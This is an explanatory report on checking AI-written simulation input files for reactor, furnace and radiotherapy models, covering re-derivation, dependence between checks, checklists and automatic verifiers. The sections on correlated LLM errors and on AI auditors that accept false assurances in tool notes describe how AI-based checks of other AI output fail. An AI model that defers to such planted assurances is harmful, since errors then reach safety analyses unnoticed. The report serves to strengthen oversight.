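Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, required the NRC to replace its non-binding schedules with fixed deadlines. It allows at most 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year for an application to keep an existing reactor running. The NRC may pause a deadline only because of a failure by the applicant. The order requires the deadlines to be long enough for a reasonably diligent applicant, and enforces them by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can recover.

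The deadlines apply to the NRC's reviewers, who decide whether to accept an analysis. A company can still spend as long as it likes checking its input files before it applies. Once the review period starts, its analysts may have to answer questions or repeat a calculation quickly, and they would be most tempted to use an AI assistant then.

The number of pages also matters. By Sinha Roy and colleagues' figures, the NRC spent roughly seven and a half minutes of staff time per page reviewing NuScale's reactor design. If AI doubled the number of pages and staff hours stayed the same, each page would get under four minutes.

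Nobody appears to have shown that the new deadlines have made reviews worse. Faster approvals alone would not show this, because reviewers can save time by dropping unnecessary questions. Researchers would need to compare how many errors reviewers found and missed in similar applications before and after the new deadlines.

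## Independent re-derivation: does a second check miss the same errors?

An analyst with only a few hours to check an AI-written input file can't trace every entry, but can independently re-derive the most important ones. Independent re-derivation means working out a value or a whole model again from the source documents, without looking at the version under review. US design rules accept an alternate calculation as one way to verify a design.

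A second answer helps little if it is wrong in the same places as the first. The tendency of two checks to miss the same error is called dependence, and it can exist between two people who have never spoken.

### Working out the value before opening the file

The order of the steps matters, because a reviewer who sees the file's value first may be drawn towards it.

1. *Choose the entries.* The reviewer picks those whose errors would do the most harm and would not stop the run, such as a density or an opening pressure.
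2. *Return to the sources.* The reviewer finds the current drawing, data sheet or operating record without relying on the assistant's references, which may lead to an outdated document.
3. *Calculate the expected value.* The reviewer writes it down, along with the largest difference that would be acceptable.
4. *Open the file and compare.*
5. *Explain any difference.* Either number may be wrong, so the reviewer looks for the cause instead of assuming that the file is at fault. The same cause, such as a misread unit, may have affected other entries.

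The inlet velocity in the graphene furnace makes a good example. Chiang and He list gas flows of 80, 20 and 0.5 standard cubic centimetres a minute, which add up to 100.5. "Standard" refers to the volume that the gas would fill at atmospheric pressure (760 torr) and, by the usual convention, 0 °C (273 K). In the furnace the pressure is only 0.8 torr, so the gas takes up 950 times as much space. At the inlet temperature of 300 K it takes up another 10% or so. The tube is 2.54 cm across, which gives an area of 5.07 cm². The velocity is therefore

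$$v = \frac{100.5}{60} \times \frac{760}{0.8} \times \frac{300}{273} \times \frac{1}{5.07} \approx 345 \text{ cm/s} = 3.45 \text{ m/s}$$

The assistant's file had a velocity of 14.6 m/s. Recalculating it from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube area corrected the error. The same calculation gives 14.6 m/s at the furnace temperature of 1,273 K, which suggests that the two temperatures were mixed up.

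The example also shows why a reviewer should set the acceptable difference beforehand. Some suppliers of gas equipment define "standard" at 20 °C, which would give 3.21 m/s, about 7% lower. A reviewer who allows a 10% difference would accept that, but a value four times too high would exceed any sensible allowance. The size of the difference is often a clue to its cause. Here the file's value is 4.24 times the expected one, which is the ratio of the two temperatures.

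### Hand estimates, second analysts and second codes

A hand estimate is the easiest kind of re-derivation, and it only needs to be accurate enough to expose a large error. For the model of graphene covering the copper, Chiang and He recommend dividing the number of places for carbon on each square metre by the rate at which carbon arrives. By their estimate, coverage should take on the order of 100 seconds, but in the faulty simulation it took half a second. They advise going through the equations whenever a simulation is more than ten times faster than the estimate, whatever explanation the assistant offers. A check this rough would not catch a flow resistance that was 20% too low.

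A second analyst who rebuilds the model from the documents can find much smaller errors, as well as misreadings of a drawing. This takes far more work, and because of the user effect the two models may differ even if neither is wrong.

Comparing more than the final result helps separate mistakes from legitimate choices. Gerstmayr and colleagues compared AI-written mechanical models with separately written expert ones on how the parts were connected as well as on the computed motion. For flexible parts, they also compared mass, geometry and natural frequencies. Before looking at how the accident unfolds, two reactor analysts could likewise compare total water volume, pipe elevations and heat losses, which should agree closely even if the analysts have divided the plant differently.

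Running the same case in a second simulation code is a good way to expose faults in the first code or its physical models. But if an engineer copies the finished input file into the second code's syntax, the wrong velocity of 14.6 m/s is copied too, and both codes give the same wrong answer. To test the input file, the engineer has to prepare the second input from the documents. Differences between codes can also cause false alarms, as they did when a physicist recreated radiotherapy margins in another program.

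### What dose recalculation catches

Radiotherapy offers unusually direct evidence that a second calculation can outperform a more elaborate check. Hospitals commonly test a complicated treatment plan by delivering it to a measuring device and comparing the measured dose with the planned one. *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (Kry et al., 2019) compared this test with recalculating the dose in a separate program.

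To find out which plans were actually bad, the researchers used results from more than 300 treatments in a national programme. In this programme, hospitals plan and deliver a treatment to a plastic model of a head and neck with radiation detectors inside. At the thresholds that clinics usually apply, the recalculation was 12 times as sensitive as the hospitals' own measurements at detecting treatments that failed. Neither method was good at detecting more modest errors.

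The ratio of 12 partly reflects how poorly the measurements did, so it doesn't mean recalculation catches nearly everything. The recalculation was also only partly independent. It used its own standard description of the treatment machine's beam, so it could reveal that a hospital had described its machine badly, but it took the scan, the outlines and the machine settings from the hospital's plan. If the planner had added a 3 mm margin instead of 6 mm, the recalculation would have confirmed the dose to the wrong volume.

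### What dependence costs

Nuclear engineers have a standard way to put numbers on dependence. It comes from NUREG/CR-1278, a handbook on human error in nuclear plants that the NRC issued as a draft in 1980. Suppose a check misses a share *k* of errors when it works alone. The chance that it misses an error that an earlier check has also missed is

$$P = a + (1 - a)\,k$$

where *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The handbook uses five levels. The table applies them to two checks that each miss 33% of errors, the rate for physicists reviewing mock radiotherapy charts.

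| Dependence | *a* | Chance that the second check misses what the first missed | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.0% | 11 |
| Low | 1/20 | 36.4% | 12 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 42.6% | 14 |
| High | 1/2 | 66.5% | 22 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 33 |

At high dependence, the second check leaves twice as many errors as an independent one would. At complete dependence it finds nothing new.

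Dependence matters even more when each check is good. If each misses only 1% of errors, two independent checks together miss 1 in 10,000, but at high dependence they miss about 50 in 10,000. A company that multiplies two small miss rates as if the checks were independent may therefore greatly underestimate how many errors get through.

The values of *a* in THERP, the handbook's method, are judgements. The 1980 draft calls them interim and says that the developers dropped an earlier scheme, which put low, moderate and high dependence at roughly 25%, 50% and 75%, because the step from no dependence to low dependence was much too large. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that engineers have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades, although nobody documented a technical basis for the values.

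Yang and Park estimated *a* from experiments in which students started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's figure for moderate dependence. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which a student failed at both actions. Pairs where no student failed at both are not among the eight, so the estimates probably overstate the typical value. They also concern one person performing two tasks rather than one person checking another's work. The table is therefore a guide to how much dependence could matter, but a poor basis for predicting the errors in a particular file.

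### What makes two checks dependent

Worksheets from a 2009 NRC training course base the level of dependence between two actions on whether the same crew performs both, whether they are close together in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether there is new information for the second.

The worksheets are for operators' actions in a plant, but their questions apply reasonably well to input files. Suppose a colleague from the same team reads the file in the same office a week later, with no new information. The worksheet gives high dependence, and 22 of the 100 errors remain. If the colleague also has new information, dependence drops to moderate, and 14 remain. Going back to the original drawings would plausibly count as new information, which is the main thing re-derivation adds to an ordinary review.

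Under the same worksheets, rereading the file immediately at the same desk counts as a completely dependent check, meaning the analyst finds no errors. That is too pessimistic for engineering, since Hanson's interviewees had found many errors in their own work.

The course also warns against expecting much from a long series of checkers. It treats the third error in a series as at least moderately dependent and the fourth as at least highly dependent. If the analyst's mistake counts as the first error and the first checker's oversight as the second, the next checker's oversight is the third. Two checks would then leave at least 14 errors out of 100, so a figure of 11 would be too low.

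Dependence also arises because some errors are harder to see. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are easy, and every reviewer misses 8% of those, while the other 50 are hard, and every reviewer misses 58%. Each reviewer still misses 33% overall, but after two reviewers have worked separately, about 17 errors remain, nearly all of them hard. The errors in the mock radiotherapy charts also ranged in difficulty. Physicists nearly always found mismatched doses, but none of them noticed a wrong CT scan. A different kind of check would help more than another reader in catching a wrong scan or an input file built from the wrong drawing.

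### What the handbook expects of checkers

The 1980 draft also estimates how often people overlook someone else's mistakes, mainly mistakes in operating valves. These estimates, too, are mostly expert judgements with wide margins of error.

- A person checking valve work misses an omission by someone else one time in ten (plausible range 5% to 50%).
- The same figure applies to errors in a written list of valves.
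- A checker misses a valve that someone has not completely opened or closed half the time (10% to 90%).
- When one person reads out a procedure and checks while the other does the work, the analyst should assume high dependence between them.

A miss rate of one in ten is optimistic for reviewing a complicated model, because radiotherapy physicists missed a third or more of the errors in treatment plans.

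Another of the draft's rules is more useful for AI-written files. Under the NRC handbook, a valve check that consists only of looking at the paperwork gets no credit. A reviewer who reads an assistant's validation log, sees that every item has passed and signs the file is doing much the same thing. The reviewer can't tell from the log, which records what the assistant reported, whether the pressure in the file is the one on the data sheet.

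An older table in the draft gives an error rate of 3% for simple arithmetic when people look over their own calculations without redoing them on another piece of paper. Elsewhere, the draft gives 1% for simple arithmetic and doesn't mention self-checking. The two figures come from different sources, so comparing them can't show the effect of self-checking, but at either rate a file with 400 calculated entries would contain several wrong values.

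### Programs written separately still fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. Estimates of how safe this would be often assumed that the versions failed independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

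Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The researchers ran a million tests on each version. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than if their failures had been independent. Different programmers had made errors on the same difficult cases, sometimes through different mistakes.

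The experiment drew strong criticism, particularly from Avizienis and others who had developed the approach, who argued that a more disciplined development process would have prevented many of the shared failures. In a 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested the assumption of independence and had not claimed that multiple versions were useless. The two positions are compatible. Better specifications and separate working methods should reduce dependence between versions, but anyone who assumes there is none needs to provide evidence for that.

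The result transfers fairly well to simulation, because two analysts working from the same drawings are in a similar position to two programmers working from the same specification. If a drawing is ambiguous about whether an elevation refers to the bottom or the centre of a pipe, both analysts may choose the same wrong reading. The input file has an advantage over those programs because a reviewer can often compare it with something outside the specification, such as the plant's measured temperature in normal operation.

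### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A second AI model is much cheaper than a second analyst. It can re-derive every value in a file within minutes, so a company no longer has to limit the check to the most important entries. Its independence is less certain, because AI models learn from overlapping text and may share misconceptions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

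Two models can more easily share an error on multiple-choice questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. A density or a pipe length has no list of options, and two models that misread a table may well misread it differently. They are more likely to agree on a wrong answer when the error comes from a common misconception, for instance about what a positive density means in MCNP. The models tested were also older than those in use in late 2026. Nobody appears to have measured shared errors between current models on simulation input files.

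A second model can still help. It helped with the finite element programs in Hamdi and colleagues' tests and with the leakage limit that Microsoft's drafting tool got wrong.

Asking the same model again is a weaker check, but it can expose unstable answers. Dowell and Shajihan, writing in STRUCTURE magazine, gave GPT-5 sketches of five structures and had it solve each one three times, with nothing carried over between attempts. It sometimes got a problem right on one attempt and wrong on another, and some answers were far off. For one structure it used three different methods. When its answer differed from their hand calculation, Dowell and Shajihan solved the problem again by another hand method to see which was right. GPT-5 is well behind current models, but disagreement between two attempts still means that at least one is wrong, while agreement may only mean that the model has repeated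 its mistake.

### When an AI checker believes another tool

A second model loses much of its value if it sees the first tool's conclusions. *Trusting the Tool*, published in October 2026, tested this with programs that contained known security flaws. AI models judged whether each piece of code was safe, with notes from a code-analysis tool. Some notes falsely listed a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing one as missing (a false alarm).

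False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models responded to an alarm by looking for the missing safety check, and often found it. They were much more likely to accept an assurance without looking. The study covered 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations from four suppliers, and the pattern held in seven models that the researchers had not used before.

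An AI-written input file can easily contain false assurances, such as a comment that the density was verified against the data sheet or a summary stating that all units are consistent. Another AI model that reads these assurances along with the file could accept them and check no further, much as the medical students did when the prescribing system raised no alert.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. The most promising instruction, to treat each assurance as a claim that needed verifying, raised accuracy by 18 points in one set of tests, but the improvement didn't appear on new data. A more successful method was to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which notes were false. For one model, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired programs. For another, the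 gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

For input files, it is safest to give the second model the source documents and the question, but not the file or the assistant's comments. The second model then derives its own value for the velocity or density, and an ordinary program compares it with the value in the file. This avoids the deference that the study found, but it can't catch an error if both models make the same one.

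### When re-derivation fails

Two calculations can agree and both be wrong if they start from the same bad source. If the data sheet for a relief valve is out of date, the assistant, the analyst and a second model will all take the same pressure from it. Repeating the calculation won't reveal the error, so somebody has to check the pressure against another source, such as a maintenance record, a measurement or the label on the valve.

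The expected value in a test may also be wrong. One test that Chiang and He set in advance required the gas in the middle of the furnace to move at twice the inlet speed. That ratio is right for smooth flow through a round tube, but their final model represents a flat slice of the furnace, and the ratio for flow between flat plates is 1.5. Early versions of the model may have used a round geometry, so the test may have been correct when they applied it. But a reviewer who used it on the flat model would reject a correct flow or, worse, adjust the model until it passed the test.

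A reviewer who has already seen the answer can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the reviewer sees 14.6 m/s in the file, then does the calculation and gets 3.45. Looking for a mistake in their own work, the reviewer notices that the furnace runs at 1,273 K, puts that temperature into the formula and gets 14.6, the same wrong value as in the file.

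## Checklists, staged tests and automatic checkers

Re-derivation covers only the values a reviewer chooses to work out again. Two of the five radiotherapy physicists who reviewed automated plans never commented on the safety margins, so they probably would not have re-derived them. With a checklist, a staged test or an automatic checker, engineers decide beforehand what to check. The evidence that this helps human reviewers comes from radiotherapy, while most tests on simulation files measured how well software finds errors.

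### Checklists

An engineer using a checklist for an AI-written input file might check whether every density has the right sign, whether every value is in the units the code expects, and which entries the assistant left at their defaults. A checklist takes little effort to write, but it only covers errors that its writers expected.

In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon and colleagues tested two checklists on plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant. Eight physicists first reviewed ten plans in their usual way, five of which contained a deliberate error. Two weeks later, they reviewed ten more, again with five errors, using a 90-item checklist. Most complained about its length, so the team cut it to 18 items by removing checks that physicists make on any plan and keeping those for errors typical of automated plans. Six residents (trainees) then used the short version while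 eight others worked without a checklist.

| Reviewers | Errors found without a checklist | Errors found with a checklist | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists (90 items) | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) | 0.02 |
| Residents (18 items) | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0.08 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the checklist had no effect. For the physicists, the errors left in the plans fell from 13 to 5.

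All the physicists worked without the checklist first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice with the tool's reports. The second study avoided this problem by assigning residents at random. However, some of those given the checklist dropped out, and the ones who stayed may have been more conscientious. The difference between the two groups of residents could also be due to chance. Since results were better with the checklist in both studies, and the studies have different flaws, the checklist probably helps, but it is uncertain how much.

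The checklist helped more with some errors than others. Physicists found 25% of wrongly scaled doses without it and 75% with it. When a plan did not cover the target as prescribed, all the physicists with the checklist noticed, but only one of the six residents with it did, and none of the residents without it. A checklist can direct reviewers to the right place, but they still have to recognise what is wrong there. For example, a reminder to check whether a nodalization is fine enough will not help a reviewer who can't judge that.

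Participants were not timed, but they said the checklist did not change how long a review took. Most reported spending less than half an hour on each plan with or without it. For input files, the main drawback of a checklist may be the work of updating it whenever the company switches to another AI model.

### Staged tests

In a staged test, the analyst adds one part of the physics at a time and checks the model before adding the next. The newcomer in Chiang and He's study modeled the graphene furnace this way in six stages: temperature, methane transport, gas flow, heat and flow together, transport in gas of varying density, and graphene growth. Before each stage, the researcher set a numerical criterion that the model had to meet as well as converge.

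Two of the stages show how the criteria work:

- *Methane transport.* With the reaction switched off, the methane level should stay the same along the furnace. Chiang and He recommend treating a difference of more than 0.01% between inlet and outlet as proof of an error.
- *Graphene growth.* The share of copper covered must stay between 0 and 1, and the methane flows must balance to within 0.3%. Switching off the reaction must also bring back the results of the previous stage.

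The methane test reveals the missing density in the transport equation only once the model includes both flow and heating, so the analyst has to repeat it at later stages. The growth criteria were too weak to rule out the model that covered the copper far too fast, so Chiang and He's recommended workflow adds the hand estimate of how long coverage should take.

The researcher tried the stages with and without four instructions taken from published research, such as the correct form of the methane equation. The table shows how many prompts each version took.

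| Stages | GPT alone | GPT with literature | Claude alone | Claude with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

The instructions worked better as commands than as background reading. But the same person did all the work, so experience with one version may have helped with the next.

False summits and silent drift still occurred. Claude had already received the instructions when it made its three faulty revisions of the growth model. Chiang and He write that the instructions prevented every error of geometry, missing physics and equation form in the stages where they applied, but their table lists errors of all three kinds in the versions with literature, including a missing copper foil.

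Staging takes time, and even with the literature, the GPT version took about four hours of active work. A reactor analyst who receives a complete file from an assistant could get some of the same benefit by switching parts of it off. For example, with the heating off and the pumps stopped, water that starts at an even temperature should stand still.

### Reading the equations off the file

A MOOSE input file lists each term of the equations separately, so ordinary software can work out which problem the file describes without running it. Song and colleagues built a verifier that does this in four steps.

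1. *Translate.* The verifier looks up each object in the file in a table that gives the term it adds to the equations, and takes the coefficients from the material data.
2. *Simplify.* It puts the equations into a standard form. Two diffusion terms with coefficients of 10 and 20, for instance, become one with a coefficient of 30.
3. *Compare.* It matches every term, boundary condition and starting condition with the intended problem. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million.
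4. *Report.* It marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. "Unresolved" means that the verifier could not decide, perhaps because its table does not include the object. It accepts a file only if every item is satisfied.

The verifier can therefore catch an error like GPT-5.4's diffusion term with no coefficient, where the file contains no wrong number for a reviewer to find.

To audit the verifier, Song and colleagues altered the experts' files. They made 962 harmless changes, such as renaming a variable or splitting a term in two, and the verifier accepted all of them. A simpler comparison of objects and values would have wrongly flagged 742 of them. They also made 1,313 changes that altered the physics, and the verifier accepted none of these. It marked 1,286 as violations and 9 as unresolved, and could not reconstruct an equation for the other 18.

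By comparison, running a sample of the altered files exposed about 3% of the errors. The verifier is therefore very good at finding these kinds of errors, at least in files that use objects covered by its table. It does not check whether the mesh is fine enough or whether the solution has converged, and it raises false alarms when a file uses different units. Song and colleagues expect the approach to work for other frameworks that spell out their equations. Codes that keep the equations inside the solver would need a different approach.

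#### Why some repairs made files worse

In the audit, the verifier compared each file with an expert's reference, which an analyst starting a new model does not have. Song and colleagues therefore also had AI models write down how they interpreted each request, and compared the files with those interpretations. The models then used the verifier's report to repair their files.

Suppose the request gives a conductivity of 30, and the model writes 30 in the file but 3 in its specification. The verifier reports a mismatch, with 3 as the expected value, and the model changes the correct 30 to 3. This happened in 30 of the 54 files that GPT-5.4 made worse after reading the report, and in 28 of the 35 that GPT-5.4 mini made worse. It almost never happened when the models checked their own files against the same specifications themselves.

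Song and colleagues scored each file by the share of items it satisfied, giving important items more weight. Compared with self-checking, the report lowered the average score by 2 to 5 percentage points for three of the seven models, raised it by about 2 points for two, and made no clear difference for the other two. Song and colleagues then corrected the specifications of the three models that had done worse, a third of the errors at a time. The report became more useful at each step, and by the last step it led to higher scores than self-checking for all three models.

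Running the repaired files would not have revealed the harm. For GPT-5.4, more files ran after repairs based on the report (143) than after self-checking (138), even though the report-based repairs had a lower average score.

### Checking both the file and the result

Input checks and output checks find different errors. *OceanCoder* (2026), which describes an AI system for ocean engineering, reports a manual audit of 100 AI-written programs. When the only test was whether a program ran, 22 faulty programs passed. Adding input checks cut this to six, and output checks caught those. One of the six gave a force of +607.23 kilonewtons instead of −607.23.

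In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) used both kinds of check in a workflow for GEOS, a code that can simulate storing carbon dioxide underground. An AI model interprets the request and writes the parts of the file that no fixed rule covers. Ordinary software calculates values such as the initial pressure, and checks the file before the run and the results afterwards.

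The team ran each of two flow problems ten times. When the model had documentation and examples, all 20 files had a valid format, but none passed all the checks. When ordinary software also corrected the file's structure and worked out the starting conditions and well controls, all 20 passed. However, the team had developed its rules using these two problems, so the workflow may do worse on an unfamiliar one. Experts also have to write new rules and checks for each new kind of physics.

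Physics checks can miss input files that don't match the request, as an earlier failure shows. The request was to inject carbon dioxide at 2 kg/s for four years and then stop, but the AI-written files injected 5 or 10 kg/s and did not stop after four years. The mass balance was still correct because the amount stored matched the amount injected. Engineers could find the error only by comparing the file or the stored amount with the request.

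In another test, Taverniers and colleagues put seven errors into GEOS files and turned off the input checks. Five of the runs stopped or failed a check on the results. The other two passed, one with a negative density for solid rock and one with a sealing layer as permeable as the storage rock. The normal input checks reject a negative density. The permeability is a valid value in the wrong place, so again a person or a program has to compare it with the request.

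Physics checks can also miss the effects of numerical settings. In another model, the team made the first time step a thousand times longer and turned off a feature that stabilizes the solver. The results passed every physics check but differed from the original by up to 8.6%.

### Automated plan checkers in hospitals

Radiotherapy departments have used automatic checkers in everyday work for years, partly because people tire of routine checks. Physicists interviewed for *Clinical physicists’ perceptions of weekly chart checks* mentioned human error and mental fatigue, and said that many of the checks no longer added to safety as they once had.

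*Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* (Covington, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that automated 19 of the 33 items on a department's checklist. Errors in plans and records delayed 121 treatments in the six months before the tool's release and 48 in the six months after. Physicists found about as many errors per day as before, roughly four or five. Covington and colleagues suggest that errors had become easier to see, so fewer got past the physicists. That is plausible, but the department also gave its therapists a new checklist two months after the release, and the study had no comparison department.

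The tool made its 19 checks in 2.6 seconds, compared with 258 seconds by hand. The department estimated that the tool saved 489 hours in a year. More than half of that came from dropping a repeat check and replacing another with a look at the tool's report. These two changes also gave people fewer chances to notice an error the tool had missed.

Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, tested a newer tool that checks over fifty items in about ten seconds. It found at least one error in 48.6% of 463 plans that were about to go to a physicist, and in 37.1% of 159 other plans that physicists had already approved. Because the two groups contained different plans, the drop doesn't measure what the physicists caught. Most of the errors were minor, such as scheduled imaging that differed from the prescription. According to Semeniuk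 and Wroe, the physicists' review was effective against many errors, including severe ones such as a wrong dose.

The measured error rate also depended on what the tool checked for, rising from about 25% to 55% of plans after the developers added a check on imaging. A plan that passes may therefore still contain errors the tool can't detect.

People still have to check several things that the tool does not, including whether the planner used the correct scan and whether the plan treats the intended target. Automating the routine items will help with these checks only if physicists use the saved time to do them.

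### Libraries of verified input files

Analysts can also start from a file that others have already checked. Oak Ridge National Laboratory keeps such files in VALID, a library for its SCALE nuclear codes. Most of them describe experiments in which fissile material just sustained a chain reaction. *SCALE Procedure for Verified, Archived Library of Inputs and Data (VALID)* (Marshall and Reed, 2013) describes how a file is added to the library. One qualified person builds the model from approved references and records every assumption. A second reviews the model, and a coordinator decides how thorough the review must be. Only one member of staff can change files in the library. If somebody suspects an error, the file is quarantined until the issue is resolved.

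Reviewers check whether materials and dimensions match the reference, and whether the calculated result is close to the expected one. *Only the best models are in VALID* (Marshall, 2017) calls the check by two independent people the main barrier to errors. Even so, outside users must do their own quality assurance before relying on a file in a safety analysis.

This work is expensive. The Nuclear Criticality Safety Program's *Expansion of the Verified, Archived, Library of Inputs and Data (VALID)* (2023) reports a backlog large enough to occupy three to seven full-time staff. *Expansion of the ORNL VALID Library*, by Marshall, Dupont and colleagues (2022), blames such delays on a lack of money and qualified people.

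No study seems to have compared the number of errors in verified and unverified files. The closest evidence comes from comparing collections of input files. Los Alamos National Laboratory compared its results for the same experiments with those of three other institutions and investigated differences as small as about 0.1%. It then checked 70 of its input files against the published descriptions of the experiments and revised some of the files. Shared libraries could also avoid repeated work, because separately built collections often contain errors that others have already found, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Validation of Nuclear Data Libraries (VaNDaL)* (2017).

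A library could be particularly useful with an AI assistant, because GPT-5.4 did far better in the PHITS tests at changing a working file than at writing one from scratch. If the assistant starts from a verified file, the reviewer can use ordinary software to list every changed line and concentrate on those. The list won't include a line that the assistant should have changed but didn't, such as the opening pressure of a valve the plant has since replaced.

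### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

According to Marshall's slides, VALID's reviewers need experience with the code but do not have to pass a direct test. A company could test its reviewers by giving them files with seeded errors, then counting the errors they find and the correct entries they wrongly flag. The seeded copies must stay separate from files in real use.

The developers of the Radiation Planning Assistant planned to make such a test compulsory. New users would have to find all the known errors in several plans before they could use the tool. Those who missed any would receive more training, and the developers would add missing items to the checklist. The developers have not reported whether this makes users better at finding errors in real plans.

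A test with five errors is a rough way to judge an individual reviewer. If the errors are equally hard, a reviewer who normally finds 67% of errors has about a 14% chance of finding all five. One who normally finds 88% has a 53% chance, so nearly half of these better reviewers would fail a test that required all five.

Seeded errors are more useful for finding weak points in the procedure. The test by Court and colleagues, for example, led their team to redesign the form where users enter margins. The method also works for software. Covington and colleagues tried their checker on more than 100 plans with an average of 11 errors each before relying on it.

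Nobody appears to have tested whether regularly planting errors in input files keeps reviewers alert. The programmers supervising an AI agent fixed more silent errors after seeing their results on earlier tasks, but practice could also explain the improvement.

### Every check needs a correct statement of intent

All these methods compare a file or result with a standard, and the comparison is only as reliable as that standard. For instance, the graphene researcher's test for gas speed used the wrong ratio for the final model, and an approved specification may be based on an outdated data sheet.

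*Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) describes a workflow that lets people inspect a specification before the AI writes any code. It notes that a validly formatted specification can still fail to describe the real system. Chiang and He advise engineers to write the specification without AI, covering the geometry, equations, boundary conditions and operating conditions with their units. For a reactor model, a second engineer could check this document against the drawings before the assistant starts.

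Writing a short specification takes the engineer time, but it is easier to review than a long input file and can serve as the standard for every later check. If the assistant writes the specification instead, an engineer needs to check each value against the sources before approving it, because otherwise the same misreading may end up in both the file and the specification.

### When a passed check makes people look less

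An automatic checker can also make reviewers miss more errors, as faulty alerts did in the prescribing experiment. Semeniuk and Wroe worry that trainees who use their tool from the first day may rely on it and never learn to check a plan by hand.

Suppose a file has ten errors and a reviewer working alone finds 67% of them, leaving 3.3. A checker that first removes 60% of the errors leaves four for the reviewer. If the reviewer still finds 67% of those, 1.3 remain. But if the checker's green ticks make the reviewer less careful, and the reviewer finds only 20%, 3.2 remain and the checker has made almost no difference.

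Developers try to prevent this by showing what the software has not checked. Song and colleagues' verifier lists unresolved items separately from violations. Semeniuk and Wroe's report has a section for items that a physicist still needs to review. In Covington's tool, physicists have to mark each manual check as done on the same screen as the automatic results.

None of these studies tested whether such reminders keep reviewers looking, and people can ignore them. Covington and colleagues' tool reported whether each plan included a bolus, a layer of material that some patients need on the skin to bring the right dose to the surface. Two treatments were still delayed because staff had not read that part of the report.
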